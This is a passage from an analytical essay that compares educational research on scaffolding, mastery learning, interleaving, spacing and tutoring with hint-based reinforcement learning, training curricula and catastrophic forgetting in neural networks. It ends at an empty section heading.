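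Smaller analyses by the same group had found differences. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) reported larger benefits in studies that never withdrew support than in studies that withdrew it on a fixed schedule. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues) separately pooled 35 studies and found that support adjusted to the pupil's performance did better than support that faded on a fixed schedule.

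These comparisons are between studies that also differed in subject and age group, among other things. An experiment that varied only the fading would give better evidence, but researchers can adopt the definition without testing it. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* describes a nine-week trial of AI coaching for people writing in a second language. It names fading as a defining feature of scaffolding, but the trial did not vary the rate of fading. The claim that help must fade therefore rests more on the definition than on measured results, though a fixed timetable looks like the least effective way to withdraw help.

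### Machine uses of the word

An agent scaffold is the software that lets a language model act as an agent by supplying instructions, tools, a record of earlier steps and a loop that keeps calling the model. Developers may fit it closely to a model's weaknesses, but they normally leave it in place for as long as the model is in use, so it counts as distributed intelligence by Pea's test. The scaffold does not change the model's weights, and a good score with it does not show what the model could do alone.

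Worked solutions in a prompt are similar. They change no weights either, so taking them away leaves the model as it was.

Some training methods do not withdraw their help. SkillRL turns a model's past attempts into written advice, and *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this advice stays in the prompt during testing. Another method, Skill0, withdraws its advice in stages.

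*STRETCH the Boundaries* (Yu, Lee and Feng, 2026) cites scaffolding theory, but its method includes no help that could later be withdrawn. One model switches between two roles, the "Scaffolder" and the "Learner". The Scaffolder writes new tasks and gets the highest reward for those that the Learner solves half the time, but it does not help the Learner solve them. A neutral name would make it easier to recognise this as a way of choosing tasks of medium difficulty.

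### How a hint restores the signal

In group-based reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, because all the rewards are equal. Hint-based methods typically deal with such problems by giving the model hints.

1. The model makes eight attempts at the problem without help.
2. If all eight fail, the program adds a hint to the prompt. This could be a general strategy, the first part of a worked solution, or a suggestion such as substituting t = x² in x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0.
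3. The model makes eight new attempts with the hint in view.
4. The program marks these attempts and updates the weights as usual.
5. At the test, the model gets only the problem.

Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time. The chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 1 − 0.99⁸ − 0.01⁸, or about 8%. A hint that lifts the success rate to 30% raises this chance to 1 − 0.7⁸ − 0.3⁸, or about 94%. A stronger hint can undo the gain:

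| Help | Success rate | Chance of an informative group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8% |
| A partial hint | 30% | 94% |
| Nearly the whole solution | 99% | 8% |
| The whole solution | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues extend this reasoning to advice that applies to a whole class of tasks. Let s be the class's average success rate without the advice and σ the rate with it. If the advice helps every task in the class equally, the average variance of the rewards, which they use as a measure of the learning signal, changes in proportion to

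(σ − s) × (1 − σ − s)

This is positive only if σ lies between s and 1 − s. For a class that the model solves 20% of the time, advice strengthens the signal if it raises success to less than 80%. For a class already at 50% or above, any effective advice weakens the signal.

Vygotsky's zone implies that problems a model can solve with a hint are more useful for training than problems it fails even with one. This is true, but the arithmetic predicts it without any theory of development, only because eight failed attempts with a hint are as uninformative as eight without one.

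### Why success with a hint may not carry over

Training a model on problems with hints makes it more likely to answer correctly when it has a hint, but it is tested without hints. The same weights produce its answers in both cases, so the training may also improve its answers to problems without hints. However, the model can also get better at using hints without getting better at solving problems on its own.

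A model can perform much better with written advice than without it. Thirty steps into one of Zhang and colleagues' training runs, the model was tested on a sample of simulated household tasks that involved heating something. It succeeded at 55% of them with written advice and none without it.

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens during training by comparing the gradients from hinted and unhinted attempts over the first 50 steps of training a model with 8 billion weights. The two gradients were often nearly perpendicular, so a small step that improved hinted solving did almost nothing for unhinted solving. On problems where every unhinted attempt failed and so contributed nothing, hinted attempts still produced mixed groups of successes and failures, so the update could keep favouring the hinted task. When several hints were used per failed problem instead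 of one, accuracy without hints rose faster at first and then declined.

If advice strengthens the learning signal, the informative-group formula alone implies that the best policy is to show it every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how learning with help carries over to working without it, and their experiment contradicted that policy. When tested on household tasks without advice, a model that had seen advice in every group during training scored 86.0%, one that had seen it in at most half of the groups scored 93.9%, and one that had never seen it scored 86.7%.

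### AutoScaffold

In AutoScaffold, Zhang and colleagues try to automate both the fitting and the fading of help. The teacher is a strong language model, GPT-5.5, whose weights stay fixed. The student is a much smaller model being trained with reinforcement learning. After every ten training steps, the teacher does the following.

1. It looks through the student's recent work, using up to 15 queries. It can ask for success rates, read single attempts, compare all the attempts at one task, and look up its own earlier decisions.
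2. It diagnoses what is going wrong and drafts advice for each class of tasks that needs it. For mathematics, it also decides how much of a worked solution to reveal for each problem.
3. It compares the student's success on tasks held out from training with no advice, with the current advice and with the new draft. It then keeps, replaces, combines or removes the advice.
4. It sets how often the student will see the advice, up to half of the groups in a class.

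In one run, the student had to put two objects in one place but often stopped after the first. The teacher added a procedure for finding and placing the second.

Unlike the usual difficulty filters, AutoScaffold measures the student with and without help, as in Vygotsky's example of the two children. Chaiklin's objection still applies because the comparison concerns particular skills.

The table compares the test scores, in percent, of students trained with AutoScaffold and students trained by reinforcement learning without help. Neither group had help during the test.

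| Test | Student's weights | Without help in training | AutoScaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text simulation | 1.5 billion | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| Questions that require searching | 3 billion | 42.1 | 46.1 |
| Mathematics, six tests | 4 billion | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, five harder tests | 1.5 billion | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| Correct code for graphics processors | 8 billion | 47.0 | 50.0 |

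On the household tasks, the gains were largest in the three classes where the unaided student had been weakest. The search result is also encouraging because the student gained as much on five sets of questions unlike its training questions as on the two sets it had trained on.

The comparisons have some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may contribute to the gains. For the household tasks, AutoScaffold's score is a plain average over six classes, and the baseline's evidently is not. A plain average would put the baseline at 84.6, so this mismatch does not account for the gain. On the first set of mathematics tests, SAGE, an earlier hint method with human-designed hint levels and rules, scored 70.0, practically the same as AutoScaffold.

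A more basic problem is that the teacher is far more capable than the student and may have access to reference answers for the training tasks, so the student gets information that the baseline never had. A control in which the same teacher passes on the same information in another form, such as example solutions to imitate, would help separate the effect of the scaffolding from the effect of the information.

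### Fit and fading, tested separately

In their best test of fit, Zhang and colleagues held the student constant. They took saved copies of the student from several points between steps 20 and 80 and trained each for 20 more steps in three ways: with the teacher's newly revised advice, with the previous advice, and with none. The revised advice gave the best result every time. Badly fitted help was worse than none. When the teacher's drafts were used without the check on held-out tasks, the final score fell to 79.8%, about seven points below training with no help. A fixed set of advice from Skill0 did even worse, at 78.6%, but other researchers had written it for a different student, so this result doesn't separate the effect of poor fit from the effect of never changing the advice.

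AutoScaffold provides weaker evidence about fading, because the help did not fade steadily. On household tasks, the teacher first gave more advice, then cut it almost to nothing, and later restored some for the hardest class. In the run on harder mathematics, the student saw an average of 28.7% of each solution at first, then 33.7%, and still saw 26.7% when training ended, yet it improved on problems with no hint. QuestA, an earlier method, also ends with a quarter of each solution revealed, after starting with half. Perhaps finishing a solution from the quarter mark uses most of the skills needed to solve the problem from the start.

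Wang and colleagues isolated fading better. In their method, HATCH, a single model looks at the reference solution, writes hints for the problems it has failed, and tries again. What fades is the weight that hinted attempts have in the update. This weight is

κ × rᵞ, up to a maximum of 1

where r is the number of problems on which all unhinted attempts fail, divided by that number plus the number with mixed results. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and γ sets how fast the weight drops. With κ = 1 and γ = 5, hinted attempts have a weight of 0.59 when r is 0.9, but only 0.03 when r is 0.5. The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones on nine mathematics benchmarks:

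| Weight of hinted attempts | Accuracy without hints (%) |
|---|---|
| No hinted attempts | 47.58 |
| Constant | 44.96 |
| Falls steadily on a preset schedule | 48.25 |
| Falls exponentially, in preset stages | 51.25 |
| Falls as unhinted attempts become informative | 53.76 |

All four hinted versions could make 32 extra attempts at each failed problem, so they used much more computation than the version without hints. The constant weight did poorly even with these extra attempts, so they alone cannot explain the best score. Both preset schedules beat constant help, which is good evidence for fading in this setting. The evidence for adapting the schedule is weaker, because Wang and colleagues tried three values of γ on the same benchmarks, and some of the 2.5-point lead over the best preset schedule may come from that tuning.

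A preset schedule can also fail. *ADHint* (2025) reports that training collapsed late in the run when hints shrank with time alone, and it sizes hints by the difficulty of each problem instead. *LANG* (2026), which trains models to reason in several languages, withdraws hints at a rate that depends on the difficulty of the language. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) puts hints at the hardest points of a solution and withdraws them on a fixed schedule. The paper acknowledges that an adaptive schedule might do better, but says that checking the model's mastery of every problem would take too many resources.

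These results partly resemble those from classrooms, where support adapted to performance beat fixed fading in one analysis. They differ on constant help, which was the worst option in HATCH, whereas in the 2015 pilot, studies with no fading did better than studies with fixed fading. The reasons may also overlap, because a pupil who has only worked with prompts faces a mismatch between practice and test much like the model's. Pea had this worry about software.

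Developers can also reduce the mismatch by other means. *Beacon* (2026) trains models to reason about images with tools. The model produces its answers with a hint in view, and the program then deletes the hint from the input before the update, so the model learns to give those answers to the question alone. A teacher cannot make a pupil forget the hint but remember the solution. The method should work best when the model could plausibly have given the answer without the hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints and rewards it more for hints that lead to such answers. The first model's reliance on hints stayed low with this extra reward but climbed throughout training without it. If fading works in machine learning because it reduces the mismatch, it is one of several ways to do so.

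### An old algorithm in Vygotsky's terms

Researchers can also apply the vocabulary of scaffolding to a method after the fact. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 100 million words and then tried to improve its conversation. The small model replied to a line of dialogue, and a larger model wrote a better reply. They trained the small model on these pairs using one of two existing algorithms, CPO or ORPO, which both train a model towards a preferred response and away from a rejected one.

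The researchers suggest that both algorithms can be read in Vygotskian terms. CPO, they say, keeps the student close to the teacher's examples, in a "tightly scaffolded region" of its zone of proximal development, while ORPO lets it explore more freely. They call CPO's advantage significant and infer that small models may benefit from strong scaffolding.

CPO averaged 30.90 on the BabyLM tests and ORPO 30.76. With two other versions of the small model, CPO led by 0.12 and 0.003 points. Its lead was clearer on an automatic measure of how well the parts of a text connect, where it scored 0.496 against 0.459. But people who judged dialogues by the best model from each method rated the two the same. They found both grammatical and cohesive, but poor on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence.

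Even a large advantage for CPO would not have supported the Vygotskian reading. Neither algorithm changed, and nobody measured what the student could do with and without help or withdrew help as the student improved. One could make the same claim without the zone of proximal development, by saying that CPO keeps the student closer to the teacher's replies, and test it by varying how strongly the algorithm does so.

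In a second experiment, the theory did lead to a prediction. If a learner gains most from material slightly beyond its current level, a teacher whose language gets gradually harder should do better than one who starts with the hardest language. Salhan and colleagues had a teacher model move up a standard scale for language learners, from A2 to C2, in one run and down it in another. The final average scores were 30.727 going up and 30.728 going down. In the upward run, the score was highest after the first level and fell after each later one.

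Salhan and colleagues say the result was weak because this teacher gave demonstrations without continuing feedback, so the student could imitate but not go further. But they also report that the second experiment used pairs of preferred and rejected replies, as the first did, with the same type of training objective as CPO. The teacher was a different model, and it chose from only five candidate replies at each turn, which they mention as another possible cause. They call for controlled experiments on the types of feedback. So far, the zone of proximal development has been used to explain the first experiment's success and the second's failure only after the results were known.

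## Mastery, mixed practice and spaced review

Once a pupil can work without help, a teacher must decide when to start the next unit, whether to practise topics separately or together, and how soon to review old material. Psychologists have tested all three choices on people for decades, but their results are hard to apply to networks. A network that trains on something new can lose an old skill almost completely, which rarely happens to a pupil.

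### The evidence from people

In mastery learning, a pupil moves to the next unit only after reaching a set standard on the current one, often a test score of 80% or more. Typically a class studies a unit and takes a short test, and pupils who fall below the standard get extra teaching and try again. In 1990 Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns pooled 108 controlled evaluations and found that mastery programmes raised examination scores by about half a standard deviation, with weaker pupils gaining most. That is a solid effect, but only a quarter of the gain that Benjamin Bloom, who developed mastery learning, claimed for one-to-one tutoring.

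The benefit of mastery learning depends on the programme and the test. Robert Slavin's 1987 review found almost no effect on standardised tests, as opposed to tests that researchers had written to match the lessons. According to Evidence for Learning's *Mastery learning*, a guide for Australian teachers, the approach is much less effective when pupils work at their own pace. Mastery programmes can also take more time, so some of the gain may come from the extra teaching, which would help pupils even without a rule about when to move on.

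Interleaving means mixing topics during practice (ABCABC), while blocking means finishing one topic before starting the next (AABBCC). *Similarity matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, found that interleaving had an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.67 for paintings and 0.34 for mathematics, but for words, blocking had the advantage, by 0.39. Interleaving helped most when the categories were easy to confuse with each other and the members of each category varied a lot. This fits the idea that interleaving works by letting learners compare categories, for example by noticing what distinguishes two painters when their works appear one after the other. If so, the benefit has little to do with retaining old skills.

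Spacing means spreading reviews over time. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) pooled 839 measurements from 317 experiments and found that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the final test. A gap that suits a test next week is too short for one next year. Most of that research took place in laboratories. *Retrieval, distributed and interleaved practice in the classroom*, a review of 47 classroom experiments, found that interleaving helped pupils quite consistently and spacing less so.

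### Two tasks in one set of weights

A network with two inputs, two weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is enough to show catastrophic forgetting. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the output should be 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the output should be −1. Both tasks use w₁, and one setting of the weights, w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2, solves both.

Suppose training starts with both weights at zero and continues on each task until its error is zero. Gradient descent on A raises both weights equally, but on B it changes only w₁, because B's second input is zero.

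| After training on | w₁ | w₂ | Output for A (target 1) | Output for B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A again | −0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| B again | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | −1 |

After one block of each task, the output for A is further from its target than it was before any training. While the network trains on B, the loss contains no term for A, so gradient descent adjusts w₁ to reduce the error on B even when this increases the error on A. The network would have scored full marks on a mastery test of A at the end of the first block, but that score would no longer have reflected its performance after the next block.

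Shuffling prevents the problem because when every batch contains both tasks, training can settle only where both errors are zero, at −1 and 2. When the tasks have to come one after another, the usual remedy is replay, in which the developer keeps some examples of A and mixes them into the training on B.

Another remedy is to restrict the direction of the updates. In the example, changing w₁ and w₂ by equal and opposite amounts leaves the output for A unchanged. If both weights start at 0.5, lowering w₁ by 1.5 and raising w₂ by 1.5 solves B and still solves A. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), a review of research on brains and networks, reports that such methods help networks learn tasks in sequence. It suggests that brains may also store separate tasks in separate patterns of activity, so that learning one does not disturb another.

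Larger networks fail in the same way. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a small network on images of a blurred spot. The right answer depended on the spot's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other, and an extra input indicated which task applied. The network learned both tasks perfectly when they were shuffled together, but when it was trained on one after the other, it ended up applying the second rule to everything.

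The extra input should have prevented this, but it never changes within a block, so the network can solve the current task without using it. After shuffled training, about a fifth of the units in the network's middle layer responded to the relevant feature in only one of the tasks, while none did after blocked training. Mixing the tasks therefore does more than refresh the old one, because the network has to tell the two apart only when they are mixed.

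### Trees in two gardens

People sometimes show the opposite pattern. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 adults played a gardening game. Each trial showed a picture of a tree and one of two gardens, and the player decided whether to plant the tree. How well it grew depended on how leafy it was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. Players had to work out these rules from the rewards.

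All players had 200 practice trials in each garden. One group did all 200 in one garden before moving to the other. Other groups switched every 20 trials, every two trials, or at random. Everyone then took the same test, with new trees, the gardens in random order and no feedback.

The group that had switched only once did best overall, beating the randomly mixed group by 0.47 standard deviations. It did better even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although the mixed group had practised such changes throughout. The mixed group tended to blur the rules together, choosing more as if a single rule applied, in which leaves and branches both counted in both gardens.

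Flesch and colleagues gave the same problem to image-recognition networks. With mixed training, the networks quickly reached near-perfect accuracy in both gardens. With blocked training, which had worked best for people, the networks' accuracy on the earlier garden fell to chance after each switch.

When the researchers changed the rules so that each depended on a combination of leaves and branches that is hard to put into words, the four groups scored about the same. In another experiment, players first arranged the trees by similarity. Those who already sorted them by leaves and branches benefited most from blocked practice on the simple rules.

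This suggested that prior knowledge protects people from forgetting, so the researchers tried giving some to the network. They first trained another network to compress pictures of trees into two numbers and reconstruct the pictures from those numbers, which led it to encode leafiness and branchiness separately. When the classifier could use this encoding, it still forgot under blocked training, but less. Prior knowledge is therefore at most part of the explanation.

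Blocking also helped people in a task unlike the gardening game. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, participants read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. They had to discover for themselves that the café where a story began determined which of two patterns its events followed. People did better when the patterns came in blocks, although ordinary network models did better when they were mixed.

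These results are consistent with the meta-analysis, because "interleaving" covers different things. In most of the studies the meta-analysis pooled, learners had to tell similar categories apart, and seeing them side by side helped. In the gardening game, players had to apply conflicting rules to the same trees, and frequent switching made the rules harder to separate. The later model by Flesch and colleagues reproduces this effect by letting some of the previous trial's garden signal carry over into the next, which is harmless in a long block but muddles the signal when the gardens alternate. A second change strengthens the links between each task's signal and the units used for that task, which lets the model learn the tasks in blocks without forgetting.

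### The prompt and the weights

A language model can learn by changing its weights or by picking up a task from examples in its input, and the better order of examples may differ between the two. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compared networks that learned in each way.

The first task had 64 items that varied in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. An item's category depended on one feature in the simple version and on both in the rotated version. People tend to learn the simple kind of task better from examples presented in blocks and the rotated kind better from mixed examples.

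A network that could learn only through its weights did better with mixed examples on both the simple and the rotated version of the task, because training in blocks made it forget. The researchers then trained a network on many simple category tasks, each in blocked order, until it could solve a new one from examples alone. With its weights frozen, this network did better on simple tasks when the examples came in blocks, but it struggled with the rotated version.

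When this network could also change its weights, it reproduced both human patterns. On a simple task, it inferred the rule from the examples and made few errors, so its weights barely changed and it forgot little. On a rotated task, this approach failed, so errors caused large weight updates, and mixed order was again better.

This network's preference for blocks was expected, since its own training tasks had come in blocks. Russin and colleagues confirmed that the training data determined when the preference appeared. They therefore also tested two language models not trained for the purpose, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. An animal's colour gave one coordinate on a grid and its species the other, and the models had to work out the grid from nine of the 25 examples. In an earlier experiment, 47 of 58 people had solved this task with blocked examples and 36 of 60 with mixed ones. Both language models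 also did better with blocks. The researchers suspect this is because ordinary writing tends to keep related examples together, but they did not test that.

A developer may therefore get the best results by grouping examples in a prompt, but may need to shuffle the same examples when using them to update the weights. Both cases resemble human learning, but the resemblance does not show that the mechanisms match. People probably forget less than these networks when they learn slowly, and the interleaving advantage in people may come from comparison, as the meta-analysis suggests.

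The network also retained less when it learned from context. When Russin and colleagues randomly hid some of the earlier examples, it learned more slowly and made more errors, but it did better on a later test without any examples in view, because the errors had changed its weights. Studies of people have similarly found that easier learning in the short run goes along with poorer retention.

### School timetables for fine-tuning

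Machine learning researchers have borrowed these ideas more loosely. Xie, Du and Ban (2020) proposed *Skillearn*, a framework that turns human study habits into optimisation problems. In its version of interleaving, several models take turns training a shared component over several rounds. In its version of learning by tests, one model sets increasingly difficult tests for another, which changes its own design to pass them. The researchers report better network designs on several datasets. But the method solves all the stages jointly, so later stages influence earlier ones, which cannot happen when a person studies. Its success would therefore be weak evidence about why interleaving or testing helps people.

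In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) based the order of their training data on Bloom's taxonomy. They had ChatGPT write questions on 5,600 concepts from 45 school and university subjects, at the taxonomy's three lowest levels (remembering, understanding and applying). They left out the higher levels because such questions often have no clear answer. They then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 66,000 questions that remained after filtering.

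Their preferred order went through the taxonomy once, from remembering to applying, while cycling through all the subjects. A model trained in this order scored 57.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 55.6 for finishing one subject at a time and 54.8 for random order. The untrained model scored 55.0, so training in random order produced no gain. Two other orders modelled on school practice did not match the preferred order's gain. One finished each concept before starting the next, and the other was a "spiral" that kept returning to subjects at changing levels of difficulty.

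Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to unbalanced batches, since cycling puts every subject in every batch and the other orders may not. This explanation is sensible and does not depend on how pupils think, but it does not explain why the preferred order beat random order, which also mixes subjects. Moving from lower to higher levels of the taxonomy might explain that. Separating the effect of this progression from that of cycling would require a run with the same cycling and the levels reversed.

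A broader test gave smaller gains. Yang, Bean and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering*, used 874 multiple-choice questions from Polish medical licensing exams. They compared random order with five others: easy to hard, blocked by topic, interleaved by topic, and easy-to-hard versions of the last two. They measured difficulty either by how many exam candidates answered wrongly or by how badly six other language models did. They tested four models on three sets of medical questions.

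The study reports 144 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of six orders, four models, three datasets and two kinds of difficulty label. This number overstates the study's size, because all the training questions came from one exam and three of the six orders do not use difficulty labels. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and tests.

| Order | Difficulty judged by exam candidates | Difficulty judged by language models |
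|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.41 | 37.41 |
| Easy to hard | 37.46 | 37.83 |
| Blocked | 37.47 | 37.47 |
| Blocked, easy to hard | 37.45 | 37.78 |
| Interleaved | 38.07 | 38.07 |
| Interleaved, easy to hard | 37.48 | 38.25 |

Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 1.02 points across datasets and a highest gain of 1.81. Both figures compare random order with the order that did best on each dataset, so they overstate the gain a developer could expect when choosing an order in advance. In the table, interleaving gains 0.66 points and the best single order gains 0.84.

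The best order also varied from model to model. With the candidates' labels, easy-to-hard order raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 1.11 points and lowered Mistral's by 0.66. TinyLlama gained most from its best order, but its gains may be mostly noise, because it averaged 20.4% with random order and guessing among five options would score 20%. Plain interleaving, however, beat random order on average for every model and every dataset, the most consistent result in the study.

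Difficulty labels from language models improved all three orders that used difficulty, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The gains were significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence, but an improvement makes sense because what people find difficult is not always difficult for a model.

The blocked result is more surprising, because blocked order did slightly better than random order. If finishing one topic before starting the next made the model forget earlier topics, blocked order should have done much worse. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, too, blocking by subject scored about the same as shuffling, better on some tests and worse on others. These topics probably do not conflict as the two gardens did. The medical questions all have the same format, and a short round of fine-tuning changes little of what the model learned in pretraining. Catastrophic forgetting is a danger when tasks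 require conflicting changes to the same weights, but a change of subject does not always create that conflict.

Psychologists usually compare interleaving with blocking, which is common in textbooks, but developers of neural networks normally shuffle the training data, which already mixes the topics. A finding that pupils should mix their practice therefore gives most developers no reason to change how they train.

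### Retiring mastered questions

In reinforcement learning, a mastery rule usually applies to single questions rather than units. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They first had a 32-billion-weight model try every question in a large science collection eight times, and used its success rate to measure difficulty. They then trained a 4-billion-weight model as follows.

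1. Training starts with the easier questions, which the larger model had solved six or seven times out of eight. The rest wait in reserve.
2. During each pass, the program records how often the model being trained answers each question correctly.
3. It counts a question as mastered if the success rate is above 90%.
4. At the end of the pass, it replaces each mastered question with one of the easiest still in reserve.

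The researchers compared this rule with random selection and two fixed filters. The tests were GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and GPQA-General, the same questions without the options.

| Training questions | Available | Used per pass | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50.3 | 18.7 |
| Easy ones removed | 100,000 | 100,000 | 52.4 | 19.2 |
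| Only hard ones | 100,000 | 100,000 | 51.7 | 17.4 |
| Mastery rule | 100,000 | 13,100 | 51.9 | 18.3 |
| Mastery rule, larger pool | 461,000 | 82,400 | 54.2 | 20.6 |

With about an eighth as many questions per pass, the mastery rule still scored within about two points of every alternative on both tests. But it did not clearly produce a better model. It scored higher than random selection on one test and lower on the other, and simply removing the easy questions gave slightly higher scores on both. Gaps this small are uncertain on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions, so a single answer changes the score by about half a point.

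The last row has the best scores, but that run had a pool of more than four times as many different questions. Chen and colleagues did not apply the fixed filters to the larger pool, so the gain could come from the variety of questions, the mastery rule or both.

The rule leaves out much of what happens in a mastery classroom. Pupils who miss the standard get extra teaching, but the model is only given the same question again. A school unit also prepares pupils for the next one, whereas the replacement question may come from a different science. The rule does keep the decision to stop practising what the learner can already do. That decision is simpler to justify for models, because questions a model always solves give it no learning signal.

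A model may also forget how to answer a question that has been retired for good, a risk that Kulik and colleagues' pupils hardly faced. In the two-weight example, a perfect score on A did not guarantee that the model would still do well on A after the next block. Chen and colleagues describe no step for rechecking retired questions. Similar questions stay in training, which may be enough to prevent forgetting, and the test scores rose steadily over the run. But a rule that aims at lasting mastery would need to bring some old questions back, as Koyluoglu's selection method does when it returns to neglected groups of problems.

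### When to review

The same example shows why spacing might help a network. Once the output for A is right, its error is zero, so more practice on A right away changes nothing. After a block of B, the error on A is 1.5, so a review changes the weights again. The review also has a lasting effect, because the error on A is only 0.75 after the next block of B and 0.375 after one more round. Three blocks of A in a row followed by three of B would leave the error on A at 1.5.

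Next-word prediction works similarly. When the model gives the right token a probability of p, the size of the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the text is repeated immediately, when p is 0.9, that factor is 0.1. If training on other text first lowers p to 0.4, the factor is 0.6. This resembles a common explanation of why spacing helps people, that a review does more good after some forgetting, and it fits what Russin and colleagues found about errors and retention.

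However, a network's weights do not fade while it is idle, so a gap between reviews matters only if the network trains on other material in the meantime. Ordinary training with several passes through shuffled data already spaces its reviews, because each example comes back only after roughly a full pass through the others. Pretraining on text that the model sees once has no reviews to space, except for facts that appear in several documents.

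In 2017, Hadi Amiri, Timothy Miller and Guergana Savova tried a schedule closer to flashcards. The better the network handled an example, the longer their program waited before reviewing it again. Training used between a third and a half of the data in each pass and ran about three to five times faster than ordinary training, with better results than competing methods. This is good evidence that networks can skip easy examples for a while, but weaker evidence for a spacing effect, because the schedule also changed how often each example appeared. Concentrating on difficult examples might have helped regardless of when they were reviewed.

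To test whether networks show the human spacing effect, a researcher could repeat every example the same number of times, vary only the gaps between repetitions, and measure what the network retains after different amounts of further training. If Cepeda and colleagues' result applies to networks, the best gap will grow with the amount of further training. The learning rate would have to stay constant during the repetitions so that late ones counted as much as early ones.

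## Tutoring feedback on steps, answers and examples

After a pupil has tried a problem, a teacher can mark the answer, point to the step that went wrong, explain the mistake, or show a correct solution. Neural network training has a version of each kind of feedback. Developers often justify the more detailed kinds by comparing them with one-to-one tutoring. Evidence from pupils suggests that tutoring helps, though less than its very strong reputation implies.

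### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations compared with ordinary classroom teaching. That gain would lift an average pupil to the 98th percentile. The claim has inspired forty years of tutoring software, including recent chatbots.

Paul von Hippel (2024), in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, traced Bloom's two-sigma result to the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils to whole-class teaching, mastery learning or tutoring for three weeks. The fourth and fifth graders learned probability, and the eighth graders learned map-making. The tutored pupils finished about two standard deviations ahead of the whole-class pupils.

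Von Hippel thinks well of these experiments, but the tutored pupils got a lot of help besides tutoring. If they scored below 80% on a unit quiz (90% in Burke's study), they received corrections and took a new quiz, which the whole-class pupils never did. In the last week of Anania's experiment, scores on the second quiz were 30 percentage points higher than on the first. Burke's tutored pupils also had about an hour more teaching a week, and the tutors had special training. The test covered only the three weeks' material, which was new to everyone, and large gains are easier to produce on a narrow test of an unfamiliar topic.

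The mastery group helps separate these causes because its pupils got the quizzes and corrections without a tutor. They finished about 1.1 standard deviations ahead of the whole-class group. If the effects are additive, that leaves about 0.9 for tutoring, including any effect of the tutors' training.

Nobody has replicated the full effect of two standard deviations that Bloom claimed. A 1982 review of 65 studies found that tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, with 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on standardised ones. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average of 0.37, and none of the studies reached two standard deviations. A third of a standard deviation is a good result for a school programme, but it is about a sixth of Bloom's figure. Anyone who cites that figure as a reason to train models in a tutor-like way is relying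 on a result that does not hold for pupils in general.

### Tutors that respond to steps

Kurt VanLehn, who builds tutoring software, reviewed in 2011 whether more detailed feedback helps more. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) presents the results. Answer-based software responds only to the pupil's final answer. Step-based software responds to each step, such as each equation in a physics problem. Substep-based software can also discuss the reasoning behind a step. The table gives the average gain over no tutoring, in standard deviations.

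| Tutor | Number of comparisons | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human | 10 | 0.79 |

VanLehn argues that feedback on steps works better than feedback on answers, but that finer-grained feedback or a human tutor adds little more. He calls this leveling off the interaction plateau.

Feedback on steps probably helps pupils more than feedback on answers, but the evidence is thin and the size of the advantage is unknown. Only two comparisons tested them directly. The average difference was 0.40, and only one of the two was statistically reliable. The larger gap in the table comes from separate groups of studies, which can differ in their pupils, subjects and tests. Such gaps can be misleading. The table puts substep-based tutors well below step-based ones, but in 11 direct comparisons the substep-based tutors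 were 0.16 ahead. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66, but the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used a local test or a standardised one.

Designers of step-based software must also anticipate the steps students will take, both correct and mistaken. According to VanLehn, such software can tutor a student writing an essay on why the sky is blue. For an essay on why the blues are popular, it could help only with mechanics, such as spelling and grammar, because nobody can anticipate the steps of the argument.

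### Rewards for progress

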